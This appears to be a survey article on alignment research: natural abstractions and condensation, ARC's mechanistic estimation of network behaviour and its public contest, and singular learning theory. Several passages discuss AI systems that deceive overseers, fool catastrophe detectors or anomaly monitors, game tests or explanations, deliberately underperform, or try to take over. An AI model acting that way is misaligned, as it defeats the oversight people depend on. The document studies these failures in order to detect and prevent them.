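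Wentworth is more optimistic. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that very different minds in the same environment will mostly arrive at the same concepts, because the environment favours them. His standard example is a box of gas. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful for prediction. A superintelligence would have to track the same three quantities as a physicist.

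Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give evidence from actual minds in *Natural Latents*. They observe that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so babies must already have most of the candidate meanings. Researchers have also found representations of human concepts in neural networks, and similar representations in different networks. The evidence from networks is weaker, because developers train most of them on text and photographs that people made. A system trained on other data might form different concepts.

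### Two conditions on a concept

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that explains why observed quantities vary together. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural over two or more observations if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given the latent, the observations are independent of each other.
- **Redundancy:** anyone can recover the latent from any one of the observations alone.

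The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent over two distant parts of the gas. You can estimate it from either part alone, and once you know it, measuring the molecules in one part gives you almost no more information about those in the other.

Suppose Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, and then another 1,000. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds only approximately, because she can estimate the bias from either batch alone only to within about three percentage points.

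Carol can make the bias easier to recover by rounding it to the nearest tenth. One batch then leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the rounded value, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip. Given the rounded value, the batches still share about 0.9 bits of information, because the rounded value does not show where in its range the true bias lies. Finer rounding reduces this shared information but increases the uncertainty that one batch leaves about the rounded value.

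The majority result, heads or tails, is even easier to recover. Seeing one batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority, nearly all of it from coins close to fair. But the majority fails the mediation condition badly. If Carol knows only that both batches were mostly heads, seeing 900 heads in the first should still make her expect about 900 in the second.

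Nothing satisfies the definition if each batch is a single flip. Two flips of Carol's coin match two-thirds of the time, so they are not independent. Redundancy requires that some function of the first flip always equal some function of the second. All four combinations of heads and tails can occur, so any such function is constant, and knowing a constant does not make the flips independent. The same argument rules out an exact natural latent for any two dependent quantities whose values can occur in every combination. A little noise in each measurement is enough to make every combination possible, so exact natural latents are rare, and the theory depends on its approximate version.

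### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different latents. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation and Alice's satisfies redundancy, then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's.

Given any value of Bob's latent, the two observations are independent, so anything calculated from the first is independent of anything calculated from the second. Alice's latent can be calculated from either observation, so given that value it is independent of itself, which is possible only if it is constant. Each value of Bob's latent therefore determines a single value of Alice's.

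In the approximate version, the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent once Bob's is known is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_med is the information that the observations still share given Bob's latent, and ε_red is the most uncertainty that either observation leaves about Alice's latent. If Bob uses the coin's exact bias and Alice uses the first batch's majority, the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, while the actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits. The bound gets worse as the number of observations grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two runs of 500 rather than as 1,000 observations.

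They also prove a converse. If Alice's latent satisfies mediation and she wants it to be a function of any latent Bob might use, it has to be natural. Bob could use either observation as his latent, since the two observations are trivially independent given either one. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each observation.

The converse also shows that the guarantee can be weak, because an AI that stored the raw observations and formed no concepts would satisfy the theorem. Translating its "latent" would mean calculating the human concept from scratch. The theorem also provides no method for finding the translation in a network's weights.

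The result is stronger if both latents are natural, because each then determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect both to be natural. A natural latent contains the least information that accounts for everything the observations share, so a system with limited capacity should tend to use it for prediction. It also contains everything that each observation reveals on its own, so a system that must handle faulty inputs should tend to track it. Both reasons are unproven intuitions about trained systems.

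The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post on the theory, considers what happens when they only nearly agree. Suppose Alice is sure that two files, each of a million random bits, are copies of each other. Bob thinks they are unrelated, except for a one in 2⁵⁰ chance that they are copies. If Alice is right, she needs a million bits to encode both files and Bob needs at most 50 more, so by that measure they nearly agree. But the shared bit string is a natural latent for Alice, while Bob expects the files to share almost nothing. This may be how concepts should behave, since a single decisive experiment can change which concepts a scientist uses. Still, similar predictive accuracy is not enough to guarantee a translation.

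### Condensation

A natural latent is a single undivided variable, but most knowledge has parts that apply at different scales. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers many latents at once. Condensation minimises how much a reader has to read to answer whichever questions come up. Ordinary compression makes a file as short as possible, but the reader usually has to unpack all of it to answer any question.

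Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains this with an information desk. Each notebook behind the desk has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A guest asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to minimise the total length of the notebooks fetched, regardless of how much is stored. A separate notebook on differential equations reduces this total when a guest asks about both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, because the notebooks on those subjects no longer need to repeat its contents.

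In a small example from Kirchner's *Elementary Condensation* (2026), a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools, again with equal chances. Each whole word could be stored in its own notebook, or a shared notebook could hold the topic while three others each hold one bit for the choice of word.

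| Questions | Whole words | Shared topic | Information in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Words 1 and 2 | 4 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| All three words | 6 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |

The notebooks are the latents. Eisenstat's main score is their total length, where a notebook can be shortened by relying on others that the clerk always fetches with it. No arrangement can score below the amount of information in the answers, and a condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions, as the shared-topic version does. According to Gillen and Chiang's *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026), each latent in a perfect condensation must be recoverable from any single observation it contributes to. This is redundancy again, and it holds here because either "cat" or "dog" reveals that the topic is animals.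 The latents must also satisfy certain independence conditions.

Two perfect condensations of the same data must agree, though their individual latents may differ. Suppose one person writes 0 for "cat" and "hammer" and 1 for "dog" and "saw", while another writes 0 for "cat" and "saw" and 1 for "dog" and "hammer". Neither person's bit alone determines the other's, but you can convert one into the other if you also know whether the topic is animals or tools. Eisenstat proves that this kind of conversion is always possible between perfect condensations if each latent is bundled with every latent whose tags include all of its own.

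When the scores are only nearly perfect, neighbouring latents may contain some of a concept's information. A more general theorem therefore shows that a bundle in one condensation can be recovered from a slightly larger bundle in the other, with an error that depends on how far the latents depart from the pattern of independence.

In *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), Eisenstat describes conditions under which two agents' latents match one to one. His simplest example has many dice with unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of two rolls. The match requires latents that differ clearly in which observations they affect. In a picture, a tree and one of its branches may not differ enough, because a viewer who can't see any of the area around the branch may not know even the tree's approximate shape. Without this separation, a weaker result still holds: each of one agent's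 latents is determined by a small group of the other's. Eisenstat wants less artificial examples and has yet to work out how far these results apply.

Gillen and Chiang show how the two theories are related. A natural latent whose two errors are each at most ε gives a condensation with an error of at most 2ε, in which one shared notebook holds the latent and the others hold each observation's own details. In the other direction, combining every latent that affects more than one observation gives a weak natural latent, which may take all but one of the observations to recover. Condensation can also describe structure that a single latent would merge. For example, if four clusters of points form two groups, it can use a separate latent for the centre of each cluster and each group.

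Some data have no good condensation. Suppose two questions have independent answers, each yes or no with equal probability, and a third question is whether those answers match. Any two answers determine the third, so all three contain only 2 bits. But no two answers share any information that could go in a shared notebook, so the clerk reads 3 bits when a guest asks all three questions. The clerk can only avoid this by reading more than necessary when a guest asks fewer questions. Demski adds that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed, so a notebook that would take centuries to decode counts the same as one in plain English.

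### A first test on trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell's paper reports no experiment on a trained network. Kirchner tried Eisenstat's score on small transformers and on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, using 50,000 short pieces of data in the main runs. The test compared two ways of breaking a network's internal activity into features, with random directions as a control. A sparse autoencoder finds many features, only a few of which are active at once. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the activity varies most.

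Features don't come with tags, so Kirchner tagged each one with the word positions it correlated with. On artificial data with seven hidden concepts, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It did best when Kirchner counted each feature as active in 15% of cases, the true frequency of the concepts. On the openings of children's stories, the autoencoder again beat principal components, which beat random directions. Its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a".

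The order reversed in a task where GPT-2 had to recognise that a word had appeared earlier. The shared concept was the identity of the word, one of 50, and the autoencoder used a separate feature for each. Principal components divided the words into broad groups, so a few components carried more information than a few autoencoder features. On random passages from the web, every method came within about 0.1 bits of storing each word separately.

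These results suggest that the score can rank methods of interpreting networks, but they don't test the claim about shared concepts, because Kirchner did not check whether two representations with good scores agree. Kirchner proposes checking this by training two autoencoders from different random starts. The experiment also depended on about a dozen design choices, some of which lacked a principled justification.

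### Concepts that depend on the mind

The gas example works because physics destroys all the other information, whatever the observer is like. Human values may be different. One reader of *The Plan* objects that love and humour depend on how human minds work, and so may not be natural concepts for an AI. How people would revise their values after long reflection may also depend on how their minds work. A possible reply is that to predict people, an AI has to model what they love, even if it loves nothing itself. But it might do this with thousands of small patterns, none of which corresponds to the human concept.

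Condensation partly allows for minds with different interests. Demski interprets the observed variables as the questions that matter to someone, so different questions can lead to different latents. The agreement theorem then applies only to minds that share a list of questions. The choice of questions may also explain Kirchner's null result on web text, since "what is the fourth word?" is a strange question to ask about a random passage. Kirchner suggests asking about phrases or clauses instead.

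Critics also doubt that a theory of shared information can be a theory of concepts. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) argues that information theory can describe what a representation preserves, but not the relationships and operations that people use to combine concepts and reason with them. Wentworth concedes much of this about natural latents. They may identify temperature and volume as the variables that belong in a gas law, but they reveal little about the law or how a mind should represent it. Since 2025 he has mainly looked for the next piece of the theory. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work in this area.

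Even after finding the right concept, researchers would still have to make an AI pursue it. Another reader of *The Plan* argues that human values are spread across habits, drives and principles, and that no small edit could make someone devote fifty years to a theorem they had never cared about. A third reader replies that people can plan for imagined goals nearly as well as for their own, so their ability to plan must be separable from their goals, at least for a while. The second reader accepts this for ten minutes of work on a mathematical problem, but doubts that it holds for decades.

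## The Alignment Research Center: predicting a network's behaviour from its weights

Wentworth's plan depends on finding a human concept inside a trained network. ARC began with a similar problem in 2021 but now works on one that involves no human concepts. It is trying to calculate a network's average output from its weights, more accurately than anyone could by running the network for the same length of time.

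### From hidden knowledge to heuristic arguments

ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, worked with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu to describe the original problem, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and the owner watches through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI's internal calculations may well reflect the theft, because it has to predict what happens in the vault, but the owner still sees a diamond on camera.

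The owner could train a second network, the reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond there?" She can train it only on nights when she knows the answer. On those nights, a reporter that translates what the AI has calculated gives the same answers as one that predicts what the owner would conclude from the footage. Their answers differ only when the footage misleads her, and then she has no correct answers to train on.

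ARC hopes to avoid this problem by asking why the footage looks right. On ordinary nights it shows a diamond because a diamond is in front of the camera. A formal explanation of this pattern would not apply to the night of the theft, so a program could flag that night's footage as looking right for an unusual reason. This approach, which ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection, requires a mathematical theory of what an explanation is.

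Proof is too strict a standard, since nobody can prove much about why a large network performs well. ARC settled on heuristic arguments, which are reasoned estimates that fall short of proof and can be revised when someone points out new structure. ARC gives the example of a circuit that outputs 1 if "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true, where each x is a fair coin flip. Each condition holds a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives a 1/16 chance that the circuit outputs 1. The correct chance is 1/8, because all three flips have to come up 1. The estimate is too low because both conditions depend on x₂, and anyone who notices this can correct it.

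ARC believes that if a calculation gives a result that a sensible heuristic argument makes very unlikely, some structure must explain it. Christiano (2026) notes in *Returning to ARC* that the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle. For example, a reversible circuit turns different strings of bits into different outputs. If a circuit on three bits behaved like a random shuffle of the eight possible strings, it would leave all of them unchanged with probability 1/8!, or 1 in 40,320. With ten bits, the chance is 1 in a number with more than 2,600 digits. Someone who found a large, random-looking circuit that left every ten-bit string unchanged would therefore look for a reason, such as its second half undoing its first.

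A trained neural network's correct answers are also surprising, because a network with random weights would not produce them. If the principle holds for networks, every trained network has an explanation of why it works, though perhaps one that no person could follow.

### The probability of a catastrophe

In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around a more specific goal, which it explains with a simple training scheme. Developers first build a detector C that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. It might be a team of language models that investigates each output of the main model M. The developers then want the probability that M's output is catastrophic when inputs x come from a distribution D:

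E[C(M(x))], for x drawn from D

They repeatedly adjust D to raise this probability and M to lower it. The detector may be far too slow to check every output once M is in use, so the developers have to find the dangerous behaviour beforehand.

A sufficiently capable model might fool the detector, and ARC hopes that anomaly detection will deal with this. The probability that the detector returns 1 may also be too small to estimate by sampling, as in ARC's example where three independent one-in-a-million conditions must all hold. Someone who reads the detector's internals could discover such conditions by seeing that it returns 1 only if three separate tests all do.

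Some dangerous inputs are impossible to sample. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically whenever it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. No tester can produce this input, but ARC still wants developers to be able to train the behaviour away. The distribution D must therefore be able to describe inputs that nobody can generate.

ARC imagines the explanations this requires as long formal objects that an algorithm uses to calculate the estimate. They may be as large as the network and just as hard to understand, and ARC does not expect people to read them. Most interpretability research aims instead for a partial account that a person can follow.

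### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture about when such estimates are possible. Let M be a network architecture and θ its weights. The network takes a context c and an input x, and the aim is to estimate its average output over x for a given c. The principle claims that every architecture has an estimator that works for any weights, as long as it also receives a suitable explanation π of those weights. The length of π can be at most a constant multiple of the length of θ. For every error tolerance ε, the estimator must meet three requirements:

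- **Time:** it takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- **Error:** its average squared error over random contexts is at most ε² times the average variance of the output, which is the error that 1/ε² random samples would give.
- **Method:** it is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator may take about as long as running the network 10,000 times. If the network answers yes half the time and no otherwise, its output has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the estimator's typical error must be at most 0.005.

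ARC has not formally defined "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Its estimator would therefore return 100/2ⁿ for the function that gave 1 on all hundred tested strings. If that function does return 1 on every string, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and an estimator given that explanation can return 1. The rule also applies inside the network, so a correlation between two neurons over a hundred samples is no reason to assume that they correlate in general.

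Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with prime numbers. Suppose you want to know whether the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. You score +1 for even and −1 for odd, then check 1,000 numbers and find 480 even and 520 odd. Sampling gives an average of −40/1,000, or −0.04. A mechanistic estimator might assume that the scores are as unpredictable as coin flips. The 1,000 known scores then give no information about the rest, so the estimate is −40/2³⁰, or about −0.00000004. The true average is close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is better. It would be worse if the assumption were false, but ARC claims that there would then be some heuristic argument explaining why.

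The context c prevents the explanation π from simply stating the answer, because a list of the averages for every 100-bit context would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, far too many for π to contain. The principle does not require accuracy for every context, because a network might run its context as a program, and nobody expects one fixed explanation to work for every possible program.

ARC aims only to match sampling because part of a network's behaviour may have no explanation. Suppose a function uses just the first ten bits of its input and, by chance, returns 1 on 502 of their 1,024 possible settings. An explanation can include the fact that only ten bits matter, but the estimator still has to look up the function's values. If it has time to look up 512 of them and counts each of the others as one half, its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples.

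Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare catastrophes. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁸ and the estimator is given as much time as a million runs of the network, ε is 0.001. The standard deviation of the output is about 10⁻⁹, so the principle allows a typical error of 10⁻¹². An estimator that always returned zero would be within that error. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling in every case will do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones, but the principle does not imply this.

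The principle also requires only that an explanation exist, and a second version, called "train and explain", adds a way to find it. For every training algorithm there must be an explaining algorithm that is given the same random choices, builds up π as training builds up the weights, and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If the explaining algorithm took as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

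### Following a distribution through the layers

ARC's most developed method is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, or bell curve, for which they are all zero. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, without running any inputs through the network.

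For example, a very small network takes two independent inputs, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. It applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each input. It then subtracts one result from the other and applies ReLU to the difference. After the first ReLU, each value has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so their difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If the difference followed a Gaussian, the network's average output would be 0.329.

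The true average is 0.282. The difference is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both inputs are negative, so its distribution has a sharper peak than a Gaussian. The fourth-order cumulant measures this kind of departure, and including it lowers the estimate to 0.313.

The method works much better in wide networks, because a sum of many terms is closer to a Gaussian than a single term. If the last neuron added up 128 independent differences like this one, the simple Gaussian estimate would be only about 0.04% too high.

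*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to cumulants of any order K. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. The algorithm uses the weights of one particular network, but Wu and colleagues chose those weights at random and averaged the errors over many such choices.

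The algorithm's success depended on two details. First, it has to treat cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once separately, because they are much larger than the rest. When Wu and colleagues removed this treatment and a related correction, the error stopped falling as they widened the network. Second, it stores the third-order cumulants in a factorised form. For a layer of 256 neurons, the full table would contain 256³ numbers, or about 17 million. The factorised form needs only a multiple of 256² and cuts the running time by a factor proportional to the width.

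### What the estimators have achieved

ARC's first success was with random half-spaces. The problem is to find what share of all directions lie within 90 degrees of every direction in a random set. This share is also the chance that a one-layer ReLU network returns all zeros. For two directions at right angles the share is a quarter, and for two directions 60 degrees apart it is a third, but for many directions in a high-dimensional space there is no simple formula. ARC's algorithm takes the directions one at a time, updating a polynomial that is roughly 1 in the allowed region and 0 elsewhere, and then calculates the polynomial's average exactly. The algorithm is competitive with sampling in theory and in practice. Similar methods estimate how often random assignments satisfy a random logical formula.

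For random MLPs, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², where n is the width and ε is the typical error. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and a squared error no larger than about 1/n².

The experiments used ReLU, with five random networks for each setting and about 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. At a width of 256 and with the same number of arithmetic operations, the factorised algorithm's squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower for four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with the number of layers L as (L/n)^K. With K = 4, going from two layers to eight would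 multiply this by 4⁴, or 256. The algorithm's advantage is smaller when measured in running time, because the current code spends most of that time on operations that add little to the arithmetic total.

The experiment on rare events is the closest to ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues took networks of width 256 and estimated how often a final value exceeded 3. With about as much arithmetic as the cumulant method used, sampling could run each network 5,695 times, so it was worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than 1 in 5,695. The cumulant method had a typical error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, or about 1 in 570,000. It outperformed every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

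This is good evidence that an estimator can predict events it has never observed. But in a random network, a large output comes from many small contributions that happen to add up, which is what cumulants describe. The AI system in the server example had learned one specific rule that depended on the length of the logs, and no experiment has yet tested a mechanistic estimator on anything similar.

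Wu and colleagues also used these estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, minimising the estimated error instead of the error on sampled inputs. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because its guarantees hold only for random weights and training makes the weights less random.

ARC has only partial results for trained networks. The main case it has studied is a network with a single, very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer. Cumulant propagation may fail even there, because training can make the high-order cumulants the largest ones. ARC's approach is to record certain tables of coefficients during training and pass them to the estimator as the explanation. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from those tables. When ARC reported this work in 2025, it could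 compute that sum only if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

### An open competition

In June 2026 ARC invited outsiders to improve on its algorithms. Contestants in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate each output's average within a fixed limit on arithmetic. They may use sampling and any amount of help from language models. ARC strongly expects the best algorithms to be mechanistic, and the contest tests that belief. Prizes total more than $150,000 over two phases, according to *predicting a network without running*, by the participant jamesrahenry.

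AIcrowd, which runs the contest, lists the rules for both phases in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Arithmetic operations per network | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Sampled runs this would pay for | about 65,000 | about 65,000 |
| Layers divided by width | 1/8 | 1/64 |

The last two rows follow from the others. Phase 1 was harder for ARC's own methods because their error grows with the ratio of layers to width. Phase 2, which closes on 17 October 2026, uses networks much closer to the wide ones that the theory covers.

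*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that the organisers closed Phase 1 in August after a final public rescore. ARC may learn less from the entries than it hoped. According to an earlier version of the census, one contestant reviewed 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 scored better than their own, but nearly all of those were undocumented. ARC had foreseen part of this problem and offered separate prizes for explaining an algorithm, but contestants competing on score still have a reason to keep good methods secret.

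### Five ingredients, one of them developed

Random networks are only the base case of ARC's plan. In June 2026 Winer set out, as his personal view, what the whole plan for aligning a powerful AI would need:

| Ingredient | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of computation | Working algorithms for random MLPs and several other random problems |
| Tools that detect structure during training and turn it into advice for the estimator | No non-trivial case that ARC fully understands |
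| A way to handle real-world inputs | Well-defined technical questions that ARC has hardly started on |
| A mathematical definition of the behaviour to reward | The most neglected part, in Winer's opinion |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection, which is optional | No precise conjecture; mostly on hold |

ARC's best guess is that an explanation is a kind of compression. For example, AlphaZero is a network that learned board games by playing against itself, and every one of its weights can be reproduced from the rules of the games, the training algorithm and the random numbers it used. These form a very short description of the network, but using it means repeating the whole of training. Winer suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer but faster to run than the last. He says that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

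Real-world inputs are a problem because nobody can work out by reasoning alone how often, for example, people ask a chatbot for help with homework. ARC therefore wants to learn about the data from samples and analyse only the network mechanistically. It accepts sampling for the data because nothing has optimised the world's data to look good to people.

This division can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose inputs follow a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 0, and a network fails on inputs above 3. The failure rate is 0.135%. Counting failures in 10,000 samples gives a typical error of 0.037 percentage points, over a quarter of the true rate. Using the same samples to estimate the mean, and then calculating the failure rate from it, gives a typical error of 0.0044 points. Counting would need about 69 times as many samples to be as accurate. However, the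 calculation assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian, so realizability matters for the model of the inputs too. If extreme inputs were more common than a Gaussian predicts, the result would be wrong despite its small estimated error.

A definition of good behaviour has to distinguish making the world better from making the user think it is better. If a factory owner asks an AI to reduce accidents, it could repair the machines or discourage workers from reporting injuries. Winer favours an AI that keeps the user safe, helps the user learn, and defers to the user's later judgement on hard questions. He expects it will be years before ARC can test such ideas.

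Anomaly detection is meant to deal with an AI that fools its overseers, as in the vault example that began ARC's research. Researchers would build a detector that M can fool only on purpose, and explain why M's outputs normally pass it. Developers would then penalise M for catastrophic outputs and for outputs that pass for an unusual reason. Winer admits he cannot explain even roughly how this would work, and he doubts anyone else at ARC can.

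### Obstacles and replies

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, published three posts in 2025 on obstacles to the agenda in finding explanations, detecting anomalies and estimating low probabilities. ARC recommended them to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (Hilton, 2025). Winer replies that much of what ARC now considers central came after the posts. This reply is strongest on low probabilities, where ARC now has a working method for random networks. On the other two topics, Winer reports little that an outsider could check.

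The clearest obstacle in principle is still the cryptographic argument that someone could scramble a network's weights beyond analysis. ARC's answer is to watch the network's training, but this only helps people who have a record of that training.

Even with a record, the estimator has to rely on an explanation it can't verify. Suppose a training procedure generates a million random functions and keeps the one whose average is furthest from one half. An explaining algorithm with a record of this process can output that the function is an unlucky one, but it can't give a short proof. ARC accepts unverifiable explanations, on the grounds that an accuracy guarantee for the whole procedure would make checking unnecessary. It has considered a version in which the estimator wouldn't rely on unverified explanations, but the time limit would have to grow in proportion to the number of weights. For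 a network with a billion weights, the estimate could take a billion times as long, which ARC does not consider practical.

Readers of *Returning to ARC* raised other doubts. One argued that alignment is a relation between a system, the people it serves and their circumstances, so no account of the system's computation can show which parts of that computation matter. Another asked why a model that games its tests would not learn to game the explanations too.

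Christiano answers that the estimator would give numbers, never a report of what a model is trying to do. If a chess program played badly on purpose in some positions, its estimated chance of winning would fall in those positions. For a more dangerous system, people could ask for the chance that something would look badly wrong if they investigated, and this should rise sharply when the system starts trying to take over. He concedes that this fails if the system could also deceive the investigators. On gaming, he argues that a model can show any behaviour in training, but a good mechanistic estimate would also depend on what the model would do elsewhere. This assumes that the estimate captures the model's reasoning, which ARC has not yet achieved for any trained network of interest.

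### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in summer 2026, and Jacob Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. Christiano had headed safety at the US government's main AI agency since 2024, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He presents ARC's work as a backup in case current alignment methods fail.

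He says its success depends mainly on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The other is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he puts the chance of this below one half. His evidence is from the history of mathematics, where people have discovered thousands of surprising patterns and reliably explained them, all by hand. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, now finds much more complex patterns, so he hopes it can also find their explanations.

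Christiano says that in essentially every case people have eventually understood the patterns they noticed, but mathematicians have sometimes needed decades or centuries, and the "train and explain" version allows only about as long as training took. Those cases may also be unrepresentative of the patterns in neural networks, because mathematicians tend to study questions they have some hope of answering, while gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss.

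A much smaller test, AlgZoo, is already available. It is a set of tiny networks that ARC trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Christiano says ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. One reader claims to have calculated the accuracy of a 432-parameter AlgZoo model directly from its weights, but the code is private.

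Christiano gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. These goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including for models trained on real-world data, and to use those explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that in October he again put the chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

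He also thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant probability that its researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months. He does not say what result would count as failure, so this estimate is weaker than a deadline. The AlgZoo networks would be an obvious place to look for such a result. In mid-November 2026, the newest post listed on ARC's blog was still Winer's account from June.

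## Singular learning theory: how training shapes what a network becomes

ARC wants a record of training because a network's structure forms while it trains. Singular learning theory is an attempt to explain which structure forms and when. Sumio Watanabe founded the theory as a branch of mathematical statistics, and since 2023 Timaeus has tried to turn it into a tool for alignment. If developers knew how data shape a network, they could change the data before a dangerous behaviour developed.

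### Many weights, one function

Classical statistics assumes that a model has a single best setting of its parameters and that the loss rises in every direction away from it, like the sides of a bowl. Neural networks break this assumption. For example, a network might have two weights, a and b, and output a·b·x. If the correct slope is 2, then a and b can be 1 and 2, 4 and 0.5, or any other pair whose product is 2, and all these pairs fit any data equally well. The same happens in larger networks. In a ReLU network, doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) calls a model singular, very roughly, if the map from weights to functions is not one-to-one, which is true of virtually every neural network.

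Counting weights therefore overstates a network's complexity. The learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast the set of good settings, those whose loss is within ε of the minimum, shrinks as ε gets smaller. The volume of this set shrinks like ε^λ. With one weight w and a loss of w², the good settings lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, they lie between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. If ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the first range shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

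A classical model with d weights has λ = d/2. Wang and Murfet point out in *Patterning* (2026) that λ can be much smaller in a singular model. The network above has two weights, but its λ is 1/2 because the data determine only their product.

### When a more complex solution takes over

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over weight settings and updates it on n training examples to get a posterior. Watanabe's approximation compares regions of weight space by their free energy F, which is minus the logarithm of the posterior probability of the region, before rescaling:

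F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the lowest average loss in the region. The loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the right answer. The region with the lowest free energy gets the most probability. The first term is lower for regions that fit the data better. The second comes from volume, because n examples can only distinguish losses that differ by more than about 1/n, and the share of the region with a loss within 1/n of L is about n^(−λ).

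Suppose region A has a loss of 0.10 and a learning coefficient of 5, while region B has a loss of 0.09 and a learning coefficient of 50.

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,046.1 | 1,360.5 | A |
| 48,000 | 4,853.9 | 4,858.9 | A |
| 49,000 | 4,954.0 | 4,950.0 | B |
| 100,000 | 10,057.6 | 9,575.6 | B |

The preference switches abruptly from A to B at about 49,000 examples. The odds are about 156 to 1 in favour of A at 48,000 examples and about 56 to 1 in favour of B at 49,000. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which would move the crossing point but not make the change gradual. The theory therefore predicts that learning can happen in stages, with a sudden drop in loss and a jump in complexity at the same moment.

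The formula also applies to solutions that fit the data equally well. In the server example, "stay within permissions" and "stay within permissions when the logs are short" have the same loss on the training data, because all the training logs are short. The posterior favours the rule with the lower learning coefficient, by odds of n to 1 if the coefficients differ by 1. Nobody knows whether the unconditional rule has the lower coefficient in a network's weights, even though it is shorter in English. If the conditional rule had even a slightly lower training loss, the posterior would favour it given enough data of the same kind.

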